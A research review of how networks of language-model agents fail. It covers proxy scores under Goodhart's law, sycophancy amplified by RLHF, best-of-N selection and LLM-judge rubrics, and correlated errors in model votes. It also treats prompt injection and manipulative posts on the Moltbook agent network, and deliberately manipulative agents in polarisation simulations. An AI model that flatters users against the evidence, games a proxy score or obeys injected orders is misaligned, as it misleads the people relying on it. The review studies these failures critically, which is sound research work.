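# Failure modes of interacting language-model agent systems

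## How a network of agents can come to reward the wrong thing

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and can then answer questions, write reports and write code. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, a memory and often tools such as a web browser, so it can act as well as answer. When one agent's output becomes another's input, the agents form a multi-agent system. Companies build these systems to split a long job among specialized agents, or to let agents from different departments deal with each other directly.

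*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary manufacturer that uses a network of agents to run its supply chain. One agent forecasts demand. It handles seasonal trends well, but it misreads a bar chart and takes 10.5K units for 105K. A purchasing agent then orders raw materials for 105,000 units and pays extra for fast delivery, and the agent that plans production receives the same inflated forecast. These later agents may each do their job competently, because the mistake is already in the figure they receive. Reid and colleagues point out that a system made up of safe agents is not guaranteed to be safe.

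*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a general taxonomy of such failures based on the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together, like two driving models that learned different national rules for making way for an ambulance. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate and end up worse off than they needed to be. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, for instance between pricing algorithms that keep petrol expensive. The paper covers failures caused by incompetence separately, in its discussion of risk factors, and the misread chart belongs there. This section covers the narrower problem of the loss of correctness, where correctness means agreement with a fact, proof, test or outcome that does not depend on anyone's approval.

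### Goodhart's law

Correctness often takes a lot of work to check, so designers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as votes, sales or a score. Some proxies track engagement, meaning countable attention such as clicks and comments. Others track plausibility, meaning how likely readers are to accept an output if they don't check it.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

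An output's score is M = G + E, where G is its real quality and E is everything else that affects the score, such as a confident tone. Selecting the outputs with the highest M therefore favors both high G and high E. If G and E are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, an output that scores ten points above average is, on average, only five points above average in real quality. Selecting by score still improves quality in this case, but by half as much as the scores suggest.

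Selecting outputs by score can stop helping when the error in the score (E) has a fatter tail than quality (G). A few outputs then get extremely high scores for reasons unrelated to quality, and they fill the top of the ranking. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that if the tail is thick enough, score and quality correlate negatively among the top scorers. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimising the score past that point makes the real result worse. Online attention may have a fat tail, since a few posts collect most of the votes.

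The algebra covers only part of the law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms, following the researchers Manheim and Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone.
- Extremal: the correlation holds over the ordinary range and breaks at the extremes.
- Causal: proxy and goal move together without the one producing the other, so pushing on the proxy leaves the goal where it was.
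- Adversarial: some other party learns what the measure is and games it.

Only the adversarial mechanism requires someone to deliberately exploit the gap between the proxy and the true reward. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) locates the problem in a single component, the evaluator, and defines pressure as how aggressively the system searches for outputs that the evaluator scores highly. Two networks with the same evaluator can therefore have quite different outcomes if they apply different amounts of pressure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains why some training runs avoid the Goodhart effect, and links a smaller distance between the proxy and the true reward to a weaker effect.

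### Where the pressure acts

Pressure can act through training. The score is used to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. These changes persist in later tasks, including unscored ones.

Selection uses a vote, a ranked feed or a judge to pick some outputs out of many and hide the rest, without changing any model's weights. In the simplest version, called best-of-N, a model writes N drafts and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

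Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training a model on a score works in much the same way as best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of N drafts. Idealised training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is its score and β is the strength of the pressure, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Best-of-N also shifts weight towards high-scoring responses that the model already produces. If a model flatters the reader in 20% of its drafts and the score always ranks flattery first, the best of four drafts is flattering 59% of the time and the best of sixteen 97% of the time, although the model itself has not changed. If βr were 2 higher for flattery than for other responses, training would raise the same model's rate to about 65%. Neither method would produce flattery from a model that never flattered,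 because both only change how often existing responses appear.

The models' existing habits may also change information as it passes through a network, even without pressure from votes or rewards. In a small experiment without either, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. The older model GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone, and after each rewrite tried to answer the questions from the new text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The measure counts both missing and altered facts, and a humorous version for teenagers will omit some facts on purpose, so the result shows lost information more clearly than it shows spreading falsehood.

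The later sections group cases by whether the problem comes from training, selection or habit, because the remedies differ. A better training reward does not fix a feed that ranks by votes, and when the problem is habit, there is no score to repair. The categories overlap somewhat, because a habit usually comes from earlier training, and a live system can combine a model's habits with a ranking that favours them.

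### How approval produces sycophancy

The most important problem here is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is answering, regardless of the evidence. It drew public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for excessive flattery. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts the episode.

The usual explanation starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training assistants. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they like better. A preference model learns from these choices to predict which response people will favour. Further training then pushes the assistant towards responses the model scores highly. Raters who cannot check a claim may well approve of a false one because they like how it sounds, so this training can reward the assistant for making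 such claims.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons collected by Anthropic and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people chose. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses. On the hardest of 266 common misconceptions, the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a truthful, well-explained one 45% of the time.

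However, Sharma and colleagues also found in the same paper that best-of-N selection with that preference model reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy they tracked, and that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began.

Shapira and colleagues can explain why the evidence is mixed. They used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that went along with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public preference models. The responses that went along with the error scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-N selection raised sycophancy on those prompts and lowered it on the others. The 30 to 40% figure calls for some caution because the models wrote these responses under instruction and might not produce the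 same mixture unprompted.

Human raters may deserve less blame for flattery in models than early work suggested. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three collections of human choices. Raters favoured the more agreeable response by 10.6 percentage points in one collection and only 1.5 in another, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. These results weaken the simple claim that people teach models to flatter, but they do not refute it. The study trained no model on these choices, and in one collection the margin reached 23.4 points on invalid moral and interpersonal claims. Optimisation can amplify a strong preference on one type of claim even when the average preference is weak.

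Besides human raters, developers now often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs or chooses between them, sometimes with a written rubric. An LLM judge can supply the reward in training or select outputs in a running system. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy in the request. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against such rubrics. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% after training on rubrics for the opposite values. The gap is small, and the team had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to produce one; randomly chosen values shifted the rate in both directions. The experiment shows one way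 an LLM-written rubric could encourage sycophancy, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect without any training or selection. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of about seven percentage points across 14 models.

Researchers have measured other weaknesses in LLM judges, which matter most where AI systems review research. The alternative to a judge is a verifier, such as a proof checker or a software test, whose verdict depends on correctness, but many questions have no verifier.

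### Why people expect groups to help

The obvious remedy for an unreliable agent is to ask several agents and take the majority answer. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, supports this approach. It shows that a larger group is more likely to be right on a two-way question if each voter is better than chance and the voters err independently.

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has probability

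10p³(1−p)² + 5p⁴(1−p) + p⁵.

If five agents are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, a majority vote at p = 0.7 is right about 84% of the time, more often than any one agent. At p = 0.4 the vote is right only about 32% of the time, so it is wrong more often than a single agent. If all five agents make identical errors, the vote at p = 0.7 is still right only 70% of the time, because the other four votes repeat the first.

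Language models are close to that last case, because agents built on the same or similar models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a large multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choice. Models from the same company overlapped more, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies, so using better models would not solve the problem by itself.

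In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much correlated errors reduce the value of extra judges. If the errors of k voters have an average correlation φ, the voters are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Nine LLM judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.39, equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Together they labelled 72.0% of items correctly, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from nine independent judges of the same quality. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven.

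Some of the shared errors on this test may be defensible readings. The items concern whether one sentence follows from another, the right answer is whatever most of 100 human annotators said, and the annotators themselves disagreed on many items. Exam-style questions leave less room for interpretation, but the same pattern appears there. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. The vote missed many of these correct answers because models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

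Comparing a vote with the best single model slightly favors the single model, because someone has to know in advance which model is best. Without graded questions to identify it, a vote still offers some protection against picking a poor model. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, reached a similar conclusion from 67 recent models. A vote's accuracy cannot exceed the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly, and combining models rarely beat the best one. The gains that did appear came from models that failed on different questions.

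In all of these tests, the models answered separately. Agents in a network usually read one another's output first, which adds the risk of conformity. An agent conforms when it changes its answer because other agents gave a different one, rather than because of their reasons. Experiments on debating models have measured this effect. Through conformity, five agents that start with different errors can end up with the same one.

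## Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, while people can only watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026. It became famous within days because its agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and declaring humanity obsolete. Meta bought it that March and hired Schlicht and his business partner, Ben Parr, for its Superintelligence Labs, according to Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026).

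Moltbook listed 2.85 million agents on 3 March 2026, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), but far fewer took part. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), last revised in October, counted about 185,000 active agents that had written more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Activity was heaviest at the start, with half of all comments in the 60 days covered by *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) appearing by day nine.

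The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. The owner can describe the agent's personality in a text file. Moltbook supplies a second file, a checklist that the agent fetches and works through at regular intervals. The steps are to look at the feed and perhaps comment or post. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) traces the changes to these files through archived copies. The instructions include the statement that "communities need participation to thrive", but they set no shared task and offer no payment for taking part.

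### What the comments contain

*Interaction Theater* (2026), by Shekkizhar and Earle, is the most detailed study of Moltbook's comments. They collected 800,730 posts and 3,530,443 comments from 27 January to 17 February 2026, and examined whether each comment was related to its post and whether it added anything to the comments above it.

They measured the first property, specificity, by counting the words a comment shares with its post. For example, the post "Community nodes keep payment fees low" and the comment "Fees rise when nodes fail" contain eight different words, leaving out common ones such as "when". Two of the eight appear in both, so the overlap is 0.25. The researchers then subtracted the comment's average overlap with ten randomly chosen posts. If that average is 0.01, the comment's specificity is 0.24. One real comment from the site, "Great insight! Everyone follow and upvote!",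 would score about zero under almost any post.

In a sample of about 50,000 comments, 65% shared no distinguishing vocabulary with their post. Comparing words misses comments that discuss the post's topic in different words, so the study also compared meanings, using a model that places texts with similar meanings close together. Of the 56% of comments that shared no content word with their post, 29% were related to it in meaning. These are about 16% of all comments, so the share that was generic on both measures is closer to half than to two-thirds.

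The second measure, information gain, is the share of a comment's words that no earlier comment in the thread has used. If one comment is "Fees rise when nodes fail" and the next is "Fees rise when demand grows", two of the second comment's five words are new, so its gain is 40%. Across 20,000 posts, the average gain fell from 82% for the second comment to 32% for the fifteenth and 10% for the thirtieth. Some of this decline would happen in any conversation, because common words like "the" appear early. The study has no human threads for comparison. Two-word phrases repeat less easily, and 54% of them were still new in the fifteenth comment.

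Neither measure tests correctness. A false comment that repeats the post's words scores well on specificity, and a correct "This is wrong" scores zero.

Only 5% of comments were replies to other comments. These replies were more relevant. 27% shared no content word with the comment they answered, compared with 56% of comments made directly on posts. The conversational format may help, or the agents that use the reply function may be more capable.

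Shekkizhar and Earle had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify 2,000 of the comments. It labelled 28% as spam, 22% as off topic, 17% as self-promotion and 13% as substantive. The sample was stratified, with 500 comments of high specificity, 1,000 of zero specificity and 500 of negative specificity (less overlap with their own post than with random ones), so these figures do not estimate the mix on the whole site. Spam was most common in the negative group, at 43%.

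A second judge, Claude Opus 4.5, labelled 200 of the same comments and agreed with the first on 66.5% of them. Agreement was only moderate by Cohen's kappa (0.557), which discounts the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when two judges always agree. Both judges are models from the same company, so they may also make the same mistakes.

A few very busy accounts dominate all the figures based on comment counts. The 3.5 million comments came from 22,651 agents, an average of 156 each, but the median agent had commented on only four posts. The 65% figure therefore reflects the behavior of heavy commenters more than that of a typical agent.

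Zerhoudi and colleagues reached a similar result with more data, 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. A classifier trained on human arguments found no argumentative link between 64.6% of comments and what they answered. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds of the post, and 91.4% of authors whose posts drew comments never commented in their own threads. The same classifier found disagreement in only 0.01% of cases, which is probably an underestimate. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to detect open hostility in *MoltNet*, and found it in 3.6% of comments even under posts that were not hostile.

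### Votes and replies

The top 10% of posts on Moltbook received 96.64% of all upvotes, a figure that Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, attribute to Wang and colleagues. Researchers often express inequality as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every post gets the same number of votes and approaches 1 when a single post gets them all. The 96.64% figure implies a coefficient of at least 0.87. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a lower coefficient, 0.78, in their larger collection, and *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) reports 0.68 among 28,683 posts.

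The meaning of an upvote on Moltbook is unclear. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that no configuration file requires an owner to state what the agent likes to read. A vote therefore may not express any settled preference. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that a post's length and links barely predicted its upvotes, and concluded that votes carry no signal about quality. But length and links are poor measures of quality, and the study did not compare the accuracy of popular and ignored posts.

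Votes could do little to push down bad material. Posts received 163 upvotes for every downvote, and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes.

Agents also rarely commented back when another agent commented on them. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, measured reciprocity, the share of commenting links that run in both directions, at 1.1%, and Zerhoudi and colleagues measured it at 3.3%. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their figure with 22% on Twitter, but the Twitter figure counts people who follow each other, which takes one click. They also compare it with 30 to 60% in human online communities, which is still much higher.

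### Harmful and manipulative content

Estimates of harmful content on Moltbook depend heavily on the definition. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Manik and Wang found that about 18% of 39,026 posts contained "action-inducing language", which urges or instructs other agents to do something. This category includes useful technical advice as well as dangerous instructions. A narrower category is prompt injection, which is text written to make an agent that reads it follow the writer's orders instead of its owner's. *The Moltbook Illusion* reports that the Simula Research Laboratory found prompt injections in 2.6% of content.

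Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments into five levels of risk. They started from 44,376 posts that two human experts had labelled, and a program then gave every other item the label of the examples it most resembled. The three upper levels together made up 27.6% of the total:

- Toxic, 3.1%: insults, harassment, hate speech and other demeaning language.
- Manipulative, 17.3%: love-bombing, appeals to fear, anti-human or exclusionary rhetoric, and demands for obedience.
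- Malicious, 7.2%: scams, privacy leaks, instructions for abuse and other openly harmful or illegal acts.

The manipulative level is the largest and the most loosely defined. It describes a style of writing, so a sermon from the crustacean religion could be included even if it persuaded no one. There is some evidence that such posts had little influence on other agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on.

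Ten accounts produced a fifth of the content in the three upper levels. They received 368 upvotes for every downvote, which Zerhoudi and colleagues take as a sign that voting rewards harmful behaviour. But comments across the site received about 785 upvotes per downvote, so the ratio for the ten accounts mostly reflects how rarely agents downvote and is weak evidence for that conclusion.

### How much of it came from people

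Many of the posts that made Moltbook famous may have started with people. On 31 January the security company Wiz discovered that anyone could read the site's database, which showed about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that the same flaw let people post as any agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* recounts both findings. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, people exploiting such flaws created one of the best-known posts, in which an agent seemed to urge others to invent a language that humans could not read.

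Li tried to measure human involvement across the site from the timing of posts. An agent left alone checks Moltbook on a schedule, so its posts should come at regular intervals, but a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced.

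Li then looked for the first account to raise each of six viral themes and found that none was clearly autonomous. Claims of consciousness, the crustacean religion and cryptocurrency promotion all began with irregular accounts. The first anti-human manifesto came from an account in the middle range. Such manifestos fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after the site closed for 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's own instructions. The evidence on secret languages was mixed.

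The timing test has a serious weakness, however, because software can also act at irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest agents still active at the end of their study. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, yet they typically acted every few minutes or faster, and one performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person. Moltbook also shortened the interval between checks from about four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's two-week sample. An agent that posted 20 times at four-hour intervals and then 40 times at half-hour intervals would score about 1.0 without any human intervention.

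*The Moltbook Illusion* treats the shutdown as a test because it affected the two groups differently, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of which group came back first. The fall in viral themes afterwards could also be a fad wearing off. The security findings and the staged post are therefore better evidence of human involvement than the 54.8% figure, although they do not show how common that involvement was.

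Some of the volume certainly came from organised automation. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February, and that they posted nearly all of these on that day. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. In the month that Feng and colleagues studied, 57.2% of posts were machine-readable commands for creating a digital token, and on 9 February these made up 96% of posts.

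### Whether upvotes shaped what agents wrote

Moltbook's spam and empty comments cannot be the result of training on upvotes, because the agents run on general-purpose models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, and a vote on Moltbook does not change a model's weights. An agent could still adapt to upvotes in other ways, for example by noting in its memory file which posts did well.

Li, Li and Zhou tested for this kind of adaptation. They divided each agent's posts into blocks of ten and checked whether the next ten posts moved closer in meaning to the highest-scoring 30% of the block and away from the lowest-scoring 30%. To see how much movement chance would produce, they shuffled the scores within each block and repeated the test. The real and shuffled results were almost identical, and both centred on zero. The test might miss a weak response, because more than half of all posts on the site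 got no upvotes, so the top and bottom of many blocks may have been nearly tied.

Feng and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, that reward encourages posting. They found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of its posts came later. This share was about 60% among the agents with the most karma, Moltbook's running total of approval, and about 35% among agents with little karma. They took the 60% figure as a sign that reward encourages posting. But the calculation doesn't account for when the most upvoted post appeared. If an agent posts once a day for 30 days and its most upvoted post comes on day three, 90% of its posts will come afterwards even if its behaviour doesn't change.

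Their second result is that 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts that resembled their stated personality less closely after their most popular post, with average similarity falling from 0.345 to 0.256. Upvotes may have caused this, but Feng and colleagues also found that agents drift away from their descriptions over their first week whether or not anyone rewards them. An agent that joined the token craze in February would show the same change. Without a shuffled comparison like the one Li, Li and Zhou used, the effect of upvotes cannot be separated from the effect of time.

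Upvotes could also affect which posts agents see. Moltbook has a "hot" page that promotes posts with high engagement, and *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* suggests that this helps popular posts become more popular. The page's reach seems to have been small. In Li's data, 85.9% of first contacts between two agents took place under posts with fewer than ten upvotes, and only 0.5% under posts with between 100 and 999. The later comments in Li's data came mainly from busy threads, which should, if anything, have exaggerated the importance of popular posts.

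Changes to Moltbook's instructions had much clearer effects. On 8 February the site limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and their average number of actions on the first day fell from 33 to 4. Around 1 March the site added a checklist instructing agents not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. These are before-and-after comparisons on a site where many things were changing at once, and the second covers only four days after the change. Still, the drops are large and consistent with the new rules.

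Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that agents ignored advice to upvote until it became an explicit step in the March checklist. Their data provide little support for this claim. The share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%.

The empty comments more likely came from the checklist, the scripts and the models' tendencies. Shekkizhar and Earle suggest that models trained to answer one user at a time will produce something plausible in response to a feed, and that Moltbook's agents had no common goal or division of labour that would have led them to do more. They did not test this explanation, and they had no access to the agents' models or instructions. It is also impossible to tell from Moltbook what the agents would have written without votes, because every agent used the same site. Researchers can make that comparison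 on simulated platforms, where researchers control how the feed ranks posts.

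## Simulated social networks with engagement-ranked feeds

A simulated platform is a small social network that runs entirely inside a research program. Researchers write the feed rule and the agents' instructions, so they can run the same population twice and change only one thing. Most researchers build these platforms to study people and use agents as stand-ins, but the results may be better evidence about the agents than about people.

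### How a simulated platform works

Each agent starts with a persona, a short description of the person it should play, which researchers often assemble from survey answers. In each of many rounds, the program picks an agent, puts together a feed of posts, and gives the persona and the feed to a language model. The model replies with an action, such as writing a post, reposting one or following its author. The program records the action, which can change the feeds other agents receive later.

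*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) gives a typical feed rule, adapted from Reddit's ranking of "hot" posts. Leaving out a constant, a post with more likes than dislikes scores

log₁₀(v) + t/800,

where v is likes minus dislikes and t is the time of posting in seconds. A post with 100 net likes earns two points for them, and a post published 1,600 seconds later earns the same two points for being newer. Every comment also adds a like to the post it answers, so even a comment that calls a post false makes it more visible. The program then adds random noise so that agents don't all crowd onto one post. This noise has a standard deviation of about six points, while ten times as many likes adds only one point, so votes have a fairly weak influence on this feed.

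Researchers usually measure polarisation, segregation or the concentration of attention. For polarisation, they may place opinions on a scale from −1 to +1 and take the variance, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when half the agents are at each end. For segregation, they may use the E–I index, which subtracts the number of links within parties from the number between parties and divides by the total, giving −1 when no link crosses party lines. The Gini coefficient measures concentration, as it did for votes on Moltbook. None of these measures shows whether opinions are correct, since agents can agree on something false.

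### Removing the ranking

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, ran 500 agents for 10,000 steps, mainly on GPT-4o-mini. They took the agents' personas from the American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters. Each feed held ten posts, five from accounts the agent followed and five from other accounts, chosen mostly by number of reposts. Agents could repost, comment on news headlines, and follow other agents.

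Over five runs, the average E–I index was −0.84, so about 8% of links crossed party lines. The top 10% of agents had 75 to 80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts. More partisan agents had slightly more followers (correlation 0.11), but partisanship explained only about 1% of the variation in follower numbers.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes. The first four affected only the five posts from accounts the agent did not follow.

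| Condition | Change | Followers of the most-followed agent | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original platform | None | 203 | |
| Chronological | Newest posts first | 56 | Partisan agents gained more influence |
| Downplay dominant | Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | No measurable change in segregation |
| Boost other party | Favour posts from political opponents | 188 | Little change |
| Bridging | Favour posts that score well on empathy and reasoning | 168 | Cross-party links rose to about 13% |
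| Hide statistics | Remove repost and follower counts | 190 | Agents followed others more readily |
| Hide biographies | Remove biographies from follow decisions | 192 | Little change |

The chronological feed, which removed engagement ranking, had by far the largest effect on how attention was distributed. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. Popular posts no longer got extra exposure that made them more popular. But the agents remained just as segregated, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more in an unfiltered feed, but they did not test this.

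They conclude that the main problems of social media can arise without recommendation algorithms. Their results support this for segregation, but much less for unequal attention, because the original platform filled half of every feed with highly reposted posts, and inequality fell sharply when they stopped doing this. The benefit of bridging is also uncertain, because one of the five runs of the original platform had an E–I index of −0.74, the same as the average with bridging.

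Agents' tendency to engage with posts near the top of a feed helps explain why ranking influences them so much. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 13,835 GPT-4o-mini agents feeds of 40 real Twitter posts. An agent liked, shared or otherwise engaged with news 0.23 times per round when the researchers inserted two news posts at random positions, and 1.62 times when they placed two such posts first and third. In unmodified feeds, the first three posts received 70% of all engagement, and the top post received the same amount whether or not it was news. A ranking rule can therefore largely decide what gets these agents' attention, whatever the posts contain. This may be because an agent receives the whole feed as one long text, and language models often give uneven weight to different parts of a long text.

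### Recommending more contacts

Platforms also recommend people to follow and show users posts from strangers. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, 2026) compared these two practices in networks of 100 agents discussing remote work. At each of 200 steps, one agent wrote a post and every agent that received it chose an updated opinion from 11 levels. The study either added 200 permanent links to a network of about 250 links or showed each post to four extra agents. It chose the new contacts either by shared neighbours or by a score that combined closeness in the network with similarity of opinion, and it did not rank anything by engagement.

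All four recommendation methods raised polarisation above the 0.64 measured without recommendations. Adding links between agents with shared neighbours raised it least, by 0.05, and showing posts to nearby agents with similar opinions raised it most, by 0.12. The average distance from a neutral opinion also rose, from 0.80 to between 0.90 and 0.92.

Part of this effect came from more contact, because recommendations led agents to read more posts in the same number of steps. When the team stopped each run at the same number of readings, polarisation was between 0.68 and 0.72. The remaining gaps of 0.04 to 0.08 are small compared with the typical difference of about 0.15 between runs of the same condition. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that these recommendations sped up polarisation, but weaker evidence that one way of choosing contacts is worse than another.

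A few manipulative agents can also increase polarisation. In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026) turned two, four or six agents into manipulators. In the stronger version of the attack, these agents held fixed extreme opinions and posted as often as the simulation allowed. Polarisation rose further with each increase in their number. The attack worked best when the manipulators were spread across communities on both sides and pushed each community further in the direction it already leaned.

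The researchers tried several defences, including neutral moderators, random older posts in the feed, and a filter that blocked half of the deliveries of extreme posts. These reduced the damage but generally did not return polarisation to its original level. Moderators who argued against the local majority helped during an attack, but could increase polarisation when there were no manipulators. Making every agent more active worked fairly well because the manipulators no longer dominated the conversation, which suggests that much of their influence came from being more active than other agents. But the polarisation measure includes the manipulators' own fixed opinions, so some of the increase is built into the experiment.

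### How the personas are written

Polarisation on a simulated platform may come from the agents' personas instead of the platform. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, tested this on Larooij and Törnberg's platform. They kept the feed, the news and the available actions fixed, and removed political statements from the personas in three steps. They first cut the lists of what an agent loves and hates, such as "You hate Donald Trump", then party identity, such as "You are a strong Democrat", and finally the agent's past vote. After all three cuts, a persona still described the agent as, for example, slightly liberal and worried about health care.

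With full personas, the agents formed almost no links across party lines, even when the feed favoured posts from the opposing party. The largest improvement came after the researchers removed both the love and hate lists and party identity from the personas. With further cuts, the share of cross-party links approached the 21.5% that an earlier study had found among US state legislators on Twitter. Removing the same statements only from the public biographies made little difference, so the agents were mostly following their own instructions and reacting much less to one another's labels.

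The personas also exaggerated partisanship before the agents interacted. When agents with full personas rated both parties from 0 to 100, the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other was 15 points wider than among the survey respondents they represented. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that this happens because a survey records a person's position on every question but not how much the person cares. In a prompt, each answer becomes a standing instruction. Giving agents an unrelated interest, by telling them that they loved or hated soccer, left them just as politically polarised.

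It is also hard to know which persona is right. Cutting the love and hate lists brought the ratings into line with the survey but left cross-party links almost unchanged. Further cuts made the links more realistic but made the gap in ratings smaller than the real one. No version matched all the human data, so a simulation that reproduces one real statistic may still be wrong about the others.

This objection seriously weakens Larooij and Törnberg's finding on segregation. It also affects their finding on partisan influence, because the link between partisanship and reposts weakened as the statements disappeared. It does not affect their finding that attention inequality fell under a chronological feed, an effect that Michailidis and colleagues did not measure.

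The layout of a persona can change how agents behave. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the researchers wrote the same persona as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph. The same change shifted DeepSeek-V3.2's cooperation rate by about one point. In a separate simulation of a social network, lengthening the feed from five posts to ten raised the share of interaction between like-minded agents from 54% to 57%.

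### Drift towards consensus

Without strong personas, agents often agree too easily. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that simulations with aligned models (those trained to be helpful and avoid harm) often end in consensus instead of the conflict seen on real platforms. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), even populations that started out polarised always settled on a single opinion. They agreed with the statement under discussion whether the researchers worded it positively or negatively, so they seem to have favoured agreement itself over any particular position.

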